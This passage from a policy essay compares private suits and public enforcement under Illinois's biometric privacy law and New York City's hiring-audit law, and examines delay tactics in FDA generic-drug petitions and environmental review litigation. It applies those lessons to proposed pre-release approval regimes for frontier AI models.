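The missing half of the incidents is not necessarily evidence of bad faith. Securities law bases disclosure on what matters to investors, and a company as large as Alphabet can harm a small group of people without affecting its share price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticized Anthropic's filing for the same focus on investors and called for a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else.

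SB 53 and the laws modelled on it partly do that job, because they require a developer to address catastrophic risks to the public even if those risks would not affect its shareholders. But they do not cover most of the harms that Allmendinger and colleagues found missing. Disinformation that damages an election, for example, would rarely count as a catastrophic risk under these laws, so a developer could leave it out of both its safety framework and its securities filings.

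## What private suits and audits under existing AI and biometric laws show

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a person can win a lawsuit because a company never produced a form, whereas investors in a securities case have to prove that a company said something false. The 2008 Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of hands or faces. New York City's Local Law 144 also requires paperwork. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen job applicants have had to publish a bias audit of it.

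Illinois's biometric law lets individuals sue for fixed sums, and companies have paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle these suits. New York City's AI audit law leaves enforcement mainly to one agency, which has done very little to enforce it.

### Suing over a missing form

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), before a company collects a fingerprint, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It also needs consent to share the data and must publish a policy on when it will destroy the data. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or a fixed sum. That sum is $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit holds BIPA damages amendment applies retroactively*. A winning plaintiff can also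 recover lawyers' fees, although each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own.

For seven years hardly anyone used this right. Lawyers filed the first suits in 2015 against companies such as Facebook that recognised faces in photographs, and later sued employers that used fingerprint time clocks. Many plaintiffs had suffered no obvious harm, so defendants argued that they were not "aggrieved".

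The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in a case about a 14-year-old boy's school trip to a Six Flags amusement park in 2014. The park scanned Alexander Rosenbach's thumb for a season pass his mother had bought online. According to the complaint, nobody gave the family any paperwork or asked for a release, and the park kept the print although he never went back. His mother did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the print.

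In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that a violation of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act was enough to sue, without proof of actual harm. The Act gives people control over their biometric data, and a company that skips the notice and release takes that control away. Hundreds of similar cases were already pending, according to Balch & Bingham's *Illinois Supreme Court Finds Actual Harm Unnecessary for Standing* (2019), and the ruling removed one of the best defences in all of them. In 2021 Six Flags settled for $36 million and Facebook for $650 million.

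The court then had to decide how many violations a company commits when the same person uses a scanner every day. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint to open her pay stubs and her work computer. She alleged that the company did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the Act took effect. White Castle argued that it could collect her fingerprint only once, so her claim had arisen in 2008 and was too old.

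In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for Cothron by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the system had to capture her fingerprint again at each scan to compare it with the stored copy, so every scan and every transmission to the outside vendor created a separate claim. The dissenters thought this missed the point of a privacy law, because a person loses no more secrecy when a company that already has their fingerprint scans the same finger again.

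### The arithmetic for White Castle

White Castle estimated that a class of up to 9,500 current and former workers could claim more than $17 billion. That is about $1.8 million per worker, or roughly 360 reckless violations at $5,000 each. Someone who scanned in twice a day could pass 360 violations within a year.

The majority answered that judges have discretion over damages and that nothing in the Act suggested the legislature meant to bankrupt companies. But it invited the legislature to clarify its intentions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*, the legislature did so with Public Act 103-0769, which took effect on 2 August 2024 and replaced per-scan damages with damages per person.

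A worker can now recover once for each type of violation and method of collection, as Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2026) explain. Cothron alleged two types, collecting the prints and disclosing them to the vendor. If White Castle had been reckless about both, the most it could owe in fixed damages under the new rule would be

9,500 × 2 × $5,000 = $95 million,

or $19 million if it had only been negligent. The higher figure is less than 1% of the company's estimate under the old rule.

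White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker before lawyers' fees. This was far less than damages under the per-scan rule would have been, although both sides may have expected the legislature to act.

Damages counted per person can still be very large. In October 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had recklessly or intentionally violated the Act 45,600 times, once for each truck driver whose fingerprints it had taken. At $5,000 per violation, the award was $228 million. The trial judge later threw out the amount because *Cothron* had made damages discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

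These figures change the settlement calculation from the first section, where most of a weak claim's value came from the cost of the defence. A 2% chance of winning $17 billion is worth $340 million, so the defence cost hardly matters. The same chance of winning $95 million is worth $1.9 million. Fixed damages can therefore make a weak claim valuable even when it would be cheap to fight, if the defendant believes a judge might award close to the maximum.

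In Mondaq's *BIPA amendment precluding per scan recovery held retroactive*, defence lawyers complain that plaintiffs' lawyers used the threat of "annihilative damages" to raise their demands, particularly as a case approached class certification or trial. Their account is partisan, but the incentive it describes is real.

Still, most of the well-known BIPA suits do not look like misuse by the payoff test. Obtaining a release costs little, and a company that never obtained one has broken the law, so its employees have a strong claim. The better criticism is that the penalty could be far out of proportion to the breach, which is a different problem from suing over a breach that never happened.

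The suits also appear to have changed what companies did. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States. Some companies avoided Illinois altogether. Sony, for example, does not sell its robot dog there because the dog recognises faces.

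### Whether the new limit covers old scans

The 2024 amendment did not specify whether it applied to pending suits, and trial judges disagreed. On 1 April 2026 the federal Seventh Circuit appeals court held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it applied to them. Illinois courts normally apply a change to pending cases only if it affects the remedy for a violation rather than people's rights, so the court had to decide which of these the amendment changed.

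The Seventh Circuit judges considered the 2024 BIPA amendment a change of remedy. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, one of their main reasons was that the legislature had amended the section on damages but not the one on companies' duties. A company that took fingerprints without consent in 2020 had therefore still broken the law, even after the amendment.

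*Clay* does not bind Illinois courts. It was a prediction of how the state's supreme court would rule, and that court had not decided the question as of April, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell. The ruling may also send some plaintiffs back to state court. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* notes that federal courts may have to reconsider whether they have jurisdiction. They can generally hear one person's state-law claim against an out-of-state company only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and a single worker's claim would now usually be worth far less than that.

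Illinois courts do not report BIPA suits as a separate category, so it is hard to measure how far the amendment has reduced filings, but people are still suing. In August 2025, for example, a shopper sued Home Depot, alleging that cameras at its self-checkout machines had scanned his face. A large employer or retailer that forgets the consent form still faces damages of at least $1,000 for every person affected, which is enough to make a class action worthwhile for a lawyer.

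### Hiring audits in New York City

Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or sorts people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor each year to test it for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the software passes 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.84.

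Federal officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply. The audit also does not have to show that the software works. A reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German scored 6 out of 9 for English, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

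Few employers published audits or notices at first under New York City's AI audit law. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found five companies' results in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators then checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices, or about 5% and 3% of the sample.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides how much weight to give the tool, and the law offers outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision.

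The researchers called this "null compliance" because nobody outside the employer could tell whether a missing audit was a violation. The employer might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law did not apply. It might also have done an audit, disliked the result and kept it private.

An employer has some reason to do that. The top penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, so leaving one violation uncorrected for a year could cost at most

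365 × $1,500 = $547,500.

A discrimination suit could cost much more, and a published audit would help the plaintiffs. No federal agency had promised to protect employers that published audits. Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. That might mean the tools were fair, but the published ratios would also be high if employers with bad results had found reasons to conclude that the law didn't apply to them.

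### What the city did about it

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department had received few complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department preferred what she called an "education-first approach".

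Six months later the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). On one call, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

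The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers had posted the results.

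The choice of companies was a further weakness. The department took its 32 names from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed employers with published audits. It therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, and left out those that had published nothing.

The department blamed limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including handling complaints better and making more use of the city's technology experts. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had found. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that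 the department had this power and rarely used it.

Enforcement may become tougher. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. It includes pricing and subscriptions as well as algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities, so the department will have to divide its attention between hiring audits and other work.

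### How much the remedy explains

The two records are consistent with the idea that private suits make a documentation law powerful and public enforcement makes it useless, but they don't prove it, because the laws differ in too many other ways.

An employee who puts a finger on a scanner knows that the employer has taken a print, and usually knows whether there was a form to sign. A rejected applicant may not know that the employer used software, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. If New York City had allowed private suits, many applicants would have struggled to write a complaint that survived a motion to dismiss. Employers' discretion to decide whether the law covered them would have protected them from private lawyers as well as from the city. BIPA also applies throughout Illinois, and plaintiffs' lawyers have had far longer to learn how to use it.

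Texas offers a better comparison. Its biometric law, in place since 2009, also requires notice and consent, though not a written release. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The state brought its first case in 2022, suing Facebook's parent company, Meta, over the photo-tagging feature that had led to the Illinois settlement. By then, private plaintiffs in Illinois had filed well over a thousand suits.

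This is fairly strong evidence that the number of suits a documentation law produces depends more on the right to sue, combined with fixed damages, than on the paperwork. Public enforcement in Texas led to far fewer cases, but a determined official could still make one extremely expensive. Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois.

The right to sue also takes time to have an effect. Almost no one sued under BIPA in its first seven years, so a lack of early lawsuits under a new law is weak evidence that few will follow.

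### AI laws that allow private suits

No AI-specific law has yet produced a body of private cases comparable to BIPA's. The closest examples come from older laws applied to AI products, including BIPA itself. Job applicants sued HireVue, which sells automated video interviews, alleging that it collected their facial geometry without the consent BIPA requires. A federal judge in Chicago let much of the case proceed in 2024. Local Law 144 regulates the same type of product, but the applicants' BIPA claim did not require them to show how much weight any employer gave the software.

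An applicant to the pharmacy chain CVS used a Massachusetts law that was not written with AI in mind to challenge an AI hiring tool. The law bans lie detectors in hiring and requires job applications to include a notice of the ban. The applicant argued that CVS's AI-scored video interview worked as a lie detector and that its application left out the notice. In 2024 a federal judge in Boston refused to dismiss the suit.

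Two newer laws will provide a more direct test. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. Failing to do so is a civil rights violation, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A worker who files a charge with the state can eventually sue. As of June, the state had not finalised its rules on what the notice must contain, so employers can argue that they could not have known how to comply.

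California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect the same month. It requires operators to publish their procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but only if the violation injured them. The law combines BIPA's fixed sum with an injury requirement that the Illinois Supreme Court declined to read into BIPA in *Rosenbach*. That should exclude a plaintiff whose only complaint is that an operator didn't publish its procedures. The law is too new for appeals courts to have ruled on how much injury is enough.

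### Where SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall

The remedies in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are much closer to those in Local Law 144. Both leave penalties to the attorney general, and neither entitles members of the public to a fixed sum. The evidence from Illinois and Texas suggests that they will produce few suits of their own. A private plaintiff would have to sue under another law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law.

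The AI safety documentation laws leave developers less room to decide that they are not covered than Local Law 144 leaves employers. Coverage depends on computing power and revenue, so a developer cannot avoid it by changing how it describes its staff's habits. Outsiders may have to estimate the computing power, but so few companies are this large that a missing framework would be easy to notice. New York State will also have a list, since large developers must file a disclosure statement with it. The city department that enforces Local Law 144 never had a register of employers that used hiring software.

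The frontier laws give developers discretion over what their documents contain. A large developer in California must publish a framework but chooses most of the commitments in it, whereas an employer in New York City can decide whether it needs an audit but not what the auditor must calculate. Officials will therefore need people who can recognise an inadequate framework or test. The comptroller's review shows how badly such checks can go, since one group of officials found 17 times as many problems as another at the same companies. This expertise will matter most in Illinois, where large frontier developers must commission annual audits from 2028.

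A legislature could decide that public enforcement of these laws is too weak and add a private right of action. Copying BIPA would be a serious mistake, even with the 2024 limit. Suppose a developer with 50 million users in a state's jurisdiction left a required test result out of a system card, and the law gave each user $1,000. (These figures are invented.) The developer would owe

50,000,000 × $1,000 = $50 billion

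for one omission, without any multiplication per use. BIPA's fixed sum at least corresponds to something the company took from each person. A gap in a system card has no natural number of victims, so a sum per user would mostly measure how popular the product was. SB 243's injury requirement would avoid that problem, but it would also leave most framework breaches to the attorney general, because a developer can skip a safeguard for months before anyone gets hurt.

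## Delay when a document must be accepted before release

Someone who wants to delay a product's release needs a point at which the product must wait for an agency or a court to accept something. A rule that an agency must accept a safety document before release creates such a point, and each objection the agency stops to answer can lengthen the wait. Critics can also attack a document that a company only has to post on its website, but by then customers already have the product.

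American law has had similar requirements for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before anyone may sell it, and federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In both fields, people who gained from the delay learned to prolong it, and Congress or the courts eventually tried to stop them.

### When obstruction pays

Trying to cause a delay is worth the money if

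*D* × *g* > *F* + *q* × *P*,

where *D* is the expected number of days of delay, *g* is the gain from each day, *F* is the cost of filing, *q* is the chance of a penalty and *P* is its size. The chance of winning does not appear. An objection that is certain to fail can still pay if the agency takes long enough to answer it.

Vancocin, an antibiotic capsule for a serious gut infection, shows how little delay a company may need. Its maker, ViroPharma, sold about $290 million of it in 2011, or nearly $800,000 a day. Suppose that generic versions, which are cheaper copies by other manufacturers, would have taken three-quarters of those sales, so that each day without them was worth $600,000. Suppose also that an objection cost $1 million in lawyers and experts and carried no risk of a penalty. (Only the sales figure is real.) The company would break even at

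$1,000,000 ÷ $600,000 = 1.7 days.

An objection with a 2% chance of causing a 100-day delay causes two days of delay on average, so it would be worth filing even though about 49 in 50 such objections would fail. A high failure rate is therefore poor evidence that companies will stop filing them.

### Petitions against generic drugs

Anyone can file a citizen petition, for free, asking the FDA to take an action or refrain from one. A patients' group might ask for a stronger warning on a label, and a brand-name manufacturer might ask the FDA to demand more tests from a generic rival. The rival has to show that its copy delivers the drug to the body in the same way as the original, and the science is technical enough that a motivated company can usually find something to question.

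The FDA sometimes took years to answer petitions about generic drugs, and the industry complained that approvals waited for the answers, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA annual report reviews delays and activity for 505(q) petitions* (2014). Congress responded in 2007 with section 505(q) of the federal drug law, which requires the FDA to answer a petition about a pending generic within a fixed period, originally 180 days and 150 since 2012. The FDA may delay the approval only if the petition leads it to find a possible threat to public health, according to BioCentury's *FDA blasts ANDA Citizen's Petitions* (2013). Petitioners must also certify when they learned of the facts they rely on and disclose who is paying them.

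*Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) found that the FDA rejected 92% of the section 505(q) petitions filed between 2011 and 2015. Brand-name companies filed about the same share of the petitions. The FDA granted no citizen petition in full in fiscal 2014 or 2015, according to FDAnews' *FDA Releases Annual Report on Citizen Petitions, Stays of Agency Actions* (2016).

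The FDA also reports to Congress each year on how many approvals the petitions delayed, and there have been few. It counted two in fiscal 2015, according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA Raises Issue of Citizen Petitions* (2016). One approval was delayed by 28 days in fiscal 2016 and none were delayed in fiscal 2017, according to a correction on FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* page. Companies filed 25 section 505(q) petitions in fiscal 2017.

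Judging by these counts, the reform seems to have worked, but they probably understate the delay because they cover only approvals that the FDA knowingly held back. If a petition leads a reviewer to spend an extra month checking a point, nobody records that as a delay.

RAPS's *FDA Raises Concerns With 505(q) Petitions* reports that the FDA told Congress it had to put these petitions ahead of others that raised public health concerns. The agency also complained that the law did not discourage petitions "intended primarily to delay" competing drugs. The deadline protected generic manufacturers, but partly by making other petitions wait longer. Companies also still had a reason to file, because the break-even point was less than two days.

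### Why the case against ViroPharma failed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused ViroPharma of using this tactic for six years. In 2006 the FDA had made it easier to test generic versions of Vancocin, and ViroPharma petitioned the agency to require harder tests. The company then made 43 "serial, repetitive, and unsupported filings", according to FTC allegations quoted by The Source on Healthcare Price and Competition. It also started three federal court proceedings. In April 2012 the FDA rejected the petition and approved generic versions. The petition predated the 2007 reform, so the new deadline did not apply.

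If each filing had cost $1 million, all 43 would have cost about as much as ten weeks of the sales they protected. The FTC alleged that customers had overpaid by "hundreds of millions of dollars" (Jones Day, 2019).

The FTC did not sue until February 2017, nearly five years after the filings had stopped. By then another drug company, Shire, had bought ViroPharma and sold off Vancocin. The FTC relied on section 13(b) of its governing statute, which lets it go to federal court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The trial judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not alleged a current or imminent violation, but offered to let it add facts suggesting that the company would do the same for other drugs. The FTC declined and appealed, according to Faruqi & Faruqi's *The Third Circuit Weighs FTC Enforcement Power Against Abusive Pharmaceutical Brands*.

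In February 2019 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for Shire. The FTC had argued that a past violation plus a reasonable likelihood of another was enough, but the judges held the agency to the "clear text" of the statute (Locke Lord, 2019). Neither court decided whether the petitions had been a sham, according to Dechert's *The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit Court Dismisses* (2019).

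The case therefore failed because of its timing and the choice of statute, which left the penalty in the formula at zero. Even a quicker case would have been hard to win, because the Supreme Court protects requests to the government from competition law unless they are shams. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), it held that a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win and the plaintiff is using the process itself to hurt a competitor. A company with one respectable scientific argument can often keep this protection.

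Section 505(q) is easier to apply because it reduces the delay instead of punishing the petitioner. The FDA can approve the generic while the petition is pending, without proving that the petitioner acted in bad faith.

### The 30-month stay

Brand-name companies have a second, more reliable way to delay generics. They list the patents on their drugs in an FDA register called the Orange Book. A generic manufacturer that wants to sell before those patents expire must certify that they are invalid or that its product does not infringe them. If the brand-name company sues within 45 days of receiving notice of the certification, the FDA normally cannot give final approval for 30 months unless the generic manufacturer wins the suit sooner.

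A drug company can get up to two and a half years of delay just by filing a patent suit. It does not have to post security or pass the test for a preliminary injunction, and the FDA does not check whether a listed patent really covers the drug.

Some companies obtained several stays in a row by listing new patents after a generic manufacturer had applied. In *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* (2002), the FTC found that these later listings had added 4 to 40 months to the original stay for eight drugs. Congress mostly ended that practice in 2003 by limiting brand-name companies to one stay per generic application.

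A late listing could still be expensive if somebody challenged it. In November 2000 Bristol-Myers Squibb listed a new patent for its anxiety drug BuSpar just as the old one was expiring. The new patent concerned a substance the body makes from the drug. The listing kept generics off the market for about four months, until a judge ordered the company to withdraw it. BuSpar was bringing in roughly $600 million a year, so the listing protected at most about $200 million in sales. In 2003 the company agreed to pay $535 million to settle claims over the drug, so on those figures the tactic lost money.

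A 30-month stay also does not always cause 30 months of delay. *The timing of 30-month stay expirations and generic entry* (Kannappan and colleagues, 2021) found that generics typically reached the market about three years after the stay had run out. By then, other patents, continuing litigation and settlements were holding them back, so most would have been late even without the stay.

### Suing over an impact statement

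Environmental review is a closer parallel to AI safety documentation because disputes are about whether a document is good enough. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, a federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before it approves a major project that could significantly affect the environment. The agency describes the likely effects, compares alternatives and answers public comments. It may approve a harmful project as long as it has described the harm.

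NEPA contains no right to sue, so opponents use the Administrative Procedure Act, a general statute that lets people challenge the decisions of federal agencies. They argue that the environmental impact statement left something out or treated it too briefly, and that the approval was therefore "arbitrary" or "capricious". A judge who agrees usually cancels the approval and sends the agency back to do more work. This delays the project even if everyone expects the agency to reach the same conclusion in a longer document.

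*Understanding NEPA Litigation* (Breakthrough Institute, 2024) reviewed 387 National Environmental Policy Act cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022, and found that agencies won about 80% of them. On average, the appeal ended 4.2 years after the environmental review was published. Advocacy groups brought most of the suits, and ten organisations accounted for about a third.

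Challengers lost 80% of these suits, but that does not make the suits misuse. Their success rate was still far better than that of drug companies' citizen petitions, and some of the losing claims were no doubt reasonable. However, an opponent may benefit from a suit even if it fails. A developer who has borrowed money for a pipeline or a wind farm pays interest while the case continues, and investors may leave, so a lawsuit can end a project without showing that the impact statement was wrong.

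### The dispute over how much delay lawsuits cause

The 4.2-year average overstates the delay from a typical lawsuit. It is measured from the date the agency publishes its review, before anybody has sued. The sample includes only cases that reached an appeals court, which take longer than those that end earlier. And work can continue during a lawsuit unless a judge stops it or the financing falls through.

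Researchers also disagree about how common the suits are. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) estimated that opponents sue over about one in 450 decisions under the Act. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) found lawsuits over 28% of 355 large projects with full impact statements.

These findings are compatible because opponents concentrate on large, controversial projects. Agencies make tens of thousands of minor decisions under the Act each year, such as approving trail repairs, and hardly anyone sues over those. A new frontier model is much more like a pipeline than a trail repair, so the 28% figure is more relevant, although energy projects, unlike models, have neighbours with land to protect.

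Neither figure includes delays before a suit is filed. An agency that expects a challenge may spend months adding analysis that its own experts consider unnecessary. Impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. Critics of the Act blame much of this on fear of litigation. Its defenders point to understaffed agencies, uncertain budgets and developers who change their plans. Both explanations are probably right for some projects, but nobody has convincingly shown how much of the delay each accounts for.

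The same thing could happen to an AI regulator that has only a handful of experts and must deal with a dozen angry companies. It might spend months reviewing every model to make sure its decisions would hold up in court, even if it never lost a lawsuit.

### What *Seven County* changed

In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to stop examining impact statements so closely. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from Utah's Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved it in December 2021 after preparing a statement of more than 3,600 pages. A county in Colorado and several environmental groups sued, and in August 2023 an appeals court cancelled the approval. One of its main objections was that the Board had not looked closely enough at the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage.

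In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. The justices agreed that the Board did not have to study the effects of separate drilling and refining projects that it had no power to regulate. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, also described NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and said that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on what a statement covers and how much detail it contains.

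The majority also limited the remedy, so a judge who finds a gap in a statement need not cancel the approval, at least if there is no reason to think the agency would have decided differently after filling it. This reduces the main attraction of a weak claim about a document, because an opponent who finds a missing paragraph may now win on that point and still fail to stop the project.

The decision does less to reduce delay. The railway's supporters won unanimously, but three and a half years after the Board had approved it. Greater deference should lead judges to reject weak challenges sooner and make opponents less willing to pay for them. But an unsuccessful suit can still take a year, and a developer's bank may wait for the result.

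### Publication and approval in AI law

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents but does not require approval before release. If a transparency report is inadequate, the Attorney General can seek a penalty while the model stays on sale. *D* in the formula is therefore zero, and even a complaint that is free to file causes no delay. Opponents who want to stop a release have to ask a court to block it under some other law, as the four nonprofits suing to halt frontier development have done.

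In 2026, the federal government took a cautious step toward reviewing AI models before release. President Trump's 2 June executive order let developers choose to submit frontier models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The final order expressly rejected mandatory licensing, as Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* notes.

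A review without formal rules can still delay a company. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the government for using a "previously uninvoked policy tool" after a disputed evaluation of an alleged safety vulnerability in Anthropic's Fable model. Cato wanted known requirements that a company could meet in advance. That is fair even from a safety perspective, because when nobody has written down what a developer must show, an official, a rival or a campaigner can always suggest one more test.

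An intermediate design requires officials to test a model before release but gives them no power to block it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised one such proposal, for mandatory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute warned that the check would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity.

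That weakness also makes the design hard to exploit, because the developer can go ahead even if the regulator is overworked. Under a rule that required approval, the developer would have to wait, and an opponent could prolong the wait by giving the regulator more to read. A legislature has to decide whether it would rather risk a model being released without adequate review or being delayed unnecessarily. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, risking delay could easily be the better choice.

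### The MONITOR Act

Three bills before Congress would give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on 3 December 2026, has the clearest pre-release requirement. Developers would need approval to release an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They call this a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations would examine the models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

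Unless Congress provided otherwise, someone harmed by a regulator's approval could challenge it in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, as opponents of railways and pipelines do. The judge would normally review the record the regulator had when it made the decision. For a frontier model, that record would probably include the developer's safety framework, its test results and the verifier's report. Opponents could cite a missing test or an unexplained threshold as a reason to overturn the approval, just as they cite omissions in environmental impact statements.

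The default deadline for such a suit is six years, far longer than a model stays at the frontier. An opponent who wanted to delay the release would have to sue at once and persuade a judge to suspend the approval. Unlike a drug company with a listed patent, the opponent could not get a stay just by filing suit.

Campaigners would also have trouble getting into federal court. They would need to show a concrete injury, and a fear shared by millions of people that a model may one day cause a catastrophe is unlikely to count. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who sued neither prescribed nor used it. Before that, a single judge in Texas had tried to suspend the drug's approval, which was more than 22 years old. Higher courts kept the drug on the market, but the episode shows how much can depend on where a plaintiff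 files.

A competitor might find it easier to get a court to hear its challenge. Federal courts often let a company challenge a decision that brings a rival into its market, since lost sales are a concrete injury. The competitor would also have to show that its interests were among those the statute was meant to protect, and a judge might doubt that a safety law exists to protect another developer's revenue. Even so, a competitor could have both the most to gain from delay and the best chance of being heard.

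Judges would probably defer to the regulator on technical questions. *Seven County* concerned environmental reviews, but the Supreme Court had already held in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Predicting what a new model might do fits that description fairly well. But judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so a vague statutory definition of acceptable risk would be easier for opponents to challenge than a disputed test score.

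A rival can cause trouble more easily before a model is approved than after. It could send the regulator a long technical paper on a weakness in a competitor's model and ask for an investigation. If the regulator had no deadline and no rule about when it could delay approval, the process would resemble citizen petitions against generic drugs before 2007. The rule Congress adopted for those petitions would transfer well. The regulator would have to answer the objection within a fixed time and could hold the model only after finding a possible danger.

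### The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promised "due process" as well as emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

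A government approval of a model is generally easier to challenge in court than a decision not to block it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs in executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges normally cannot review a decision not to enforce. An opponent who wanted the Commerce Secretary to block a model would usually face the same obstacle. But if a developer needed a formal finding that its model met the federal standards, an opponent could try to challenge that finding in the same way as an approval.

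The government's evaluators could therefore hold up a release even without a formal licensing requirement. That would depend largely on whether a developer could go ahead when the tests ran late. Because the tests would also cover internal use, a late result could delay the company's research as well as its sales.

The FRONTIER Act would depend more on emergency orders. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version in July, and Trahan released a summary of a revised one on 19 November without Obernolte's formal backing. The revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, but the government could still block dangerous models.

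The July version shows how such a power might work. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order, both for an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order needed a written finding and expired after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. Each order had to state the conditions for lifting it.

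A developer could ask for a rapid hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Any lawsuit had to go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then to the appeals court there, so nobody could look for a sympathetic judge elsewhere. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The section would also have been the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have ruled out the kind of improvised intervention Cato complained about.

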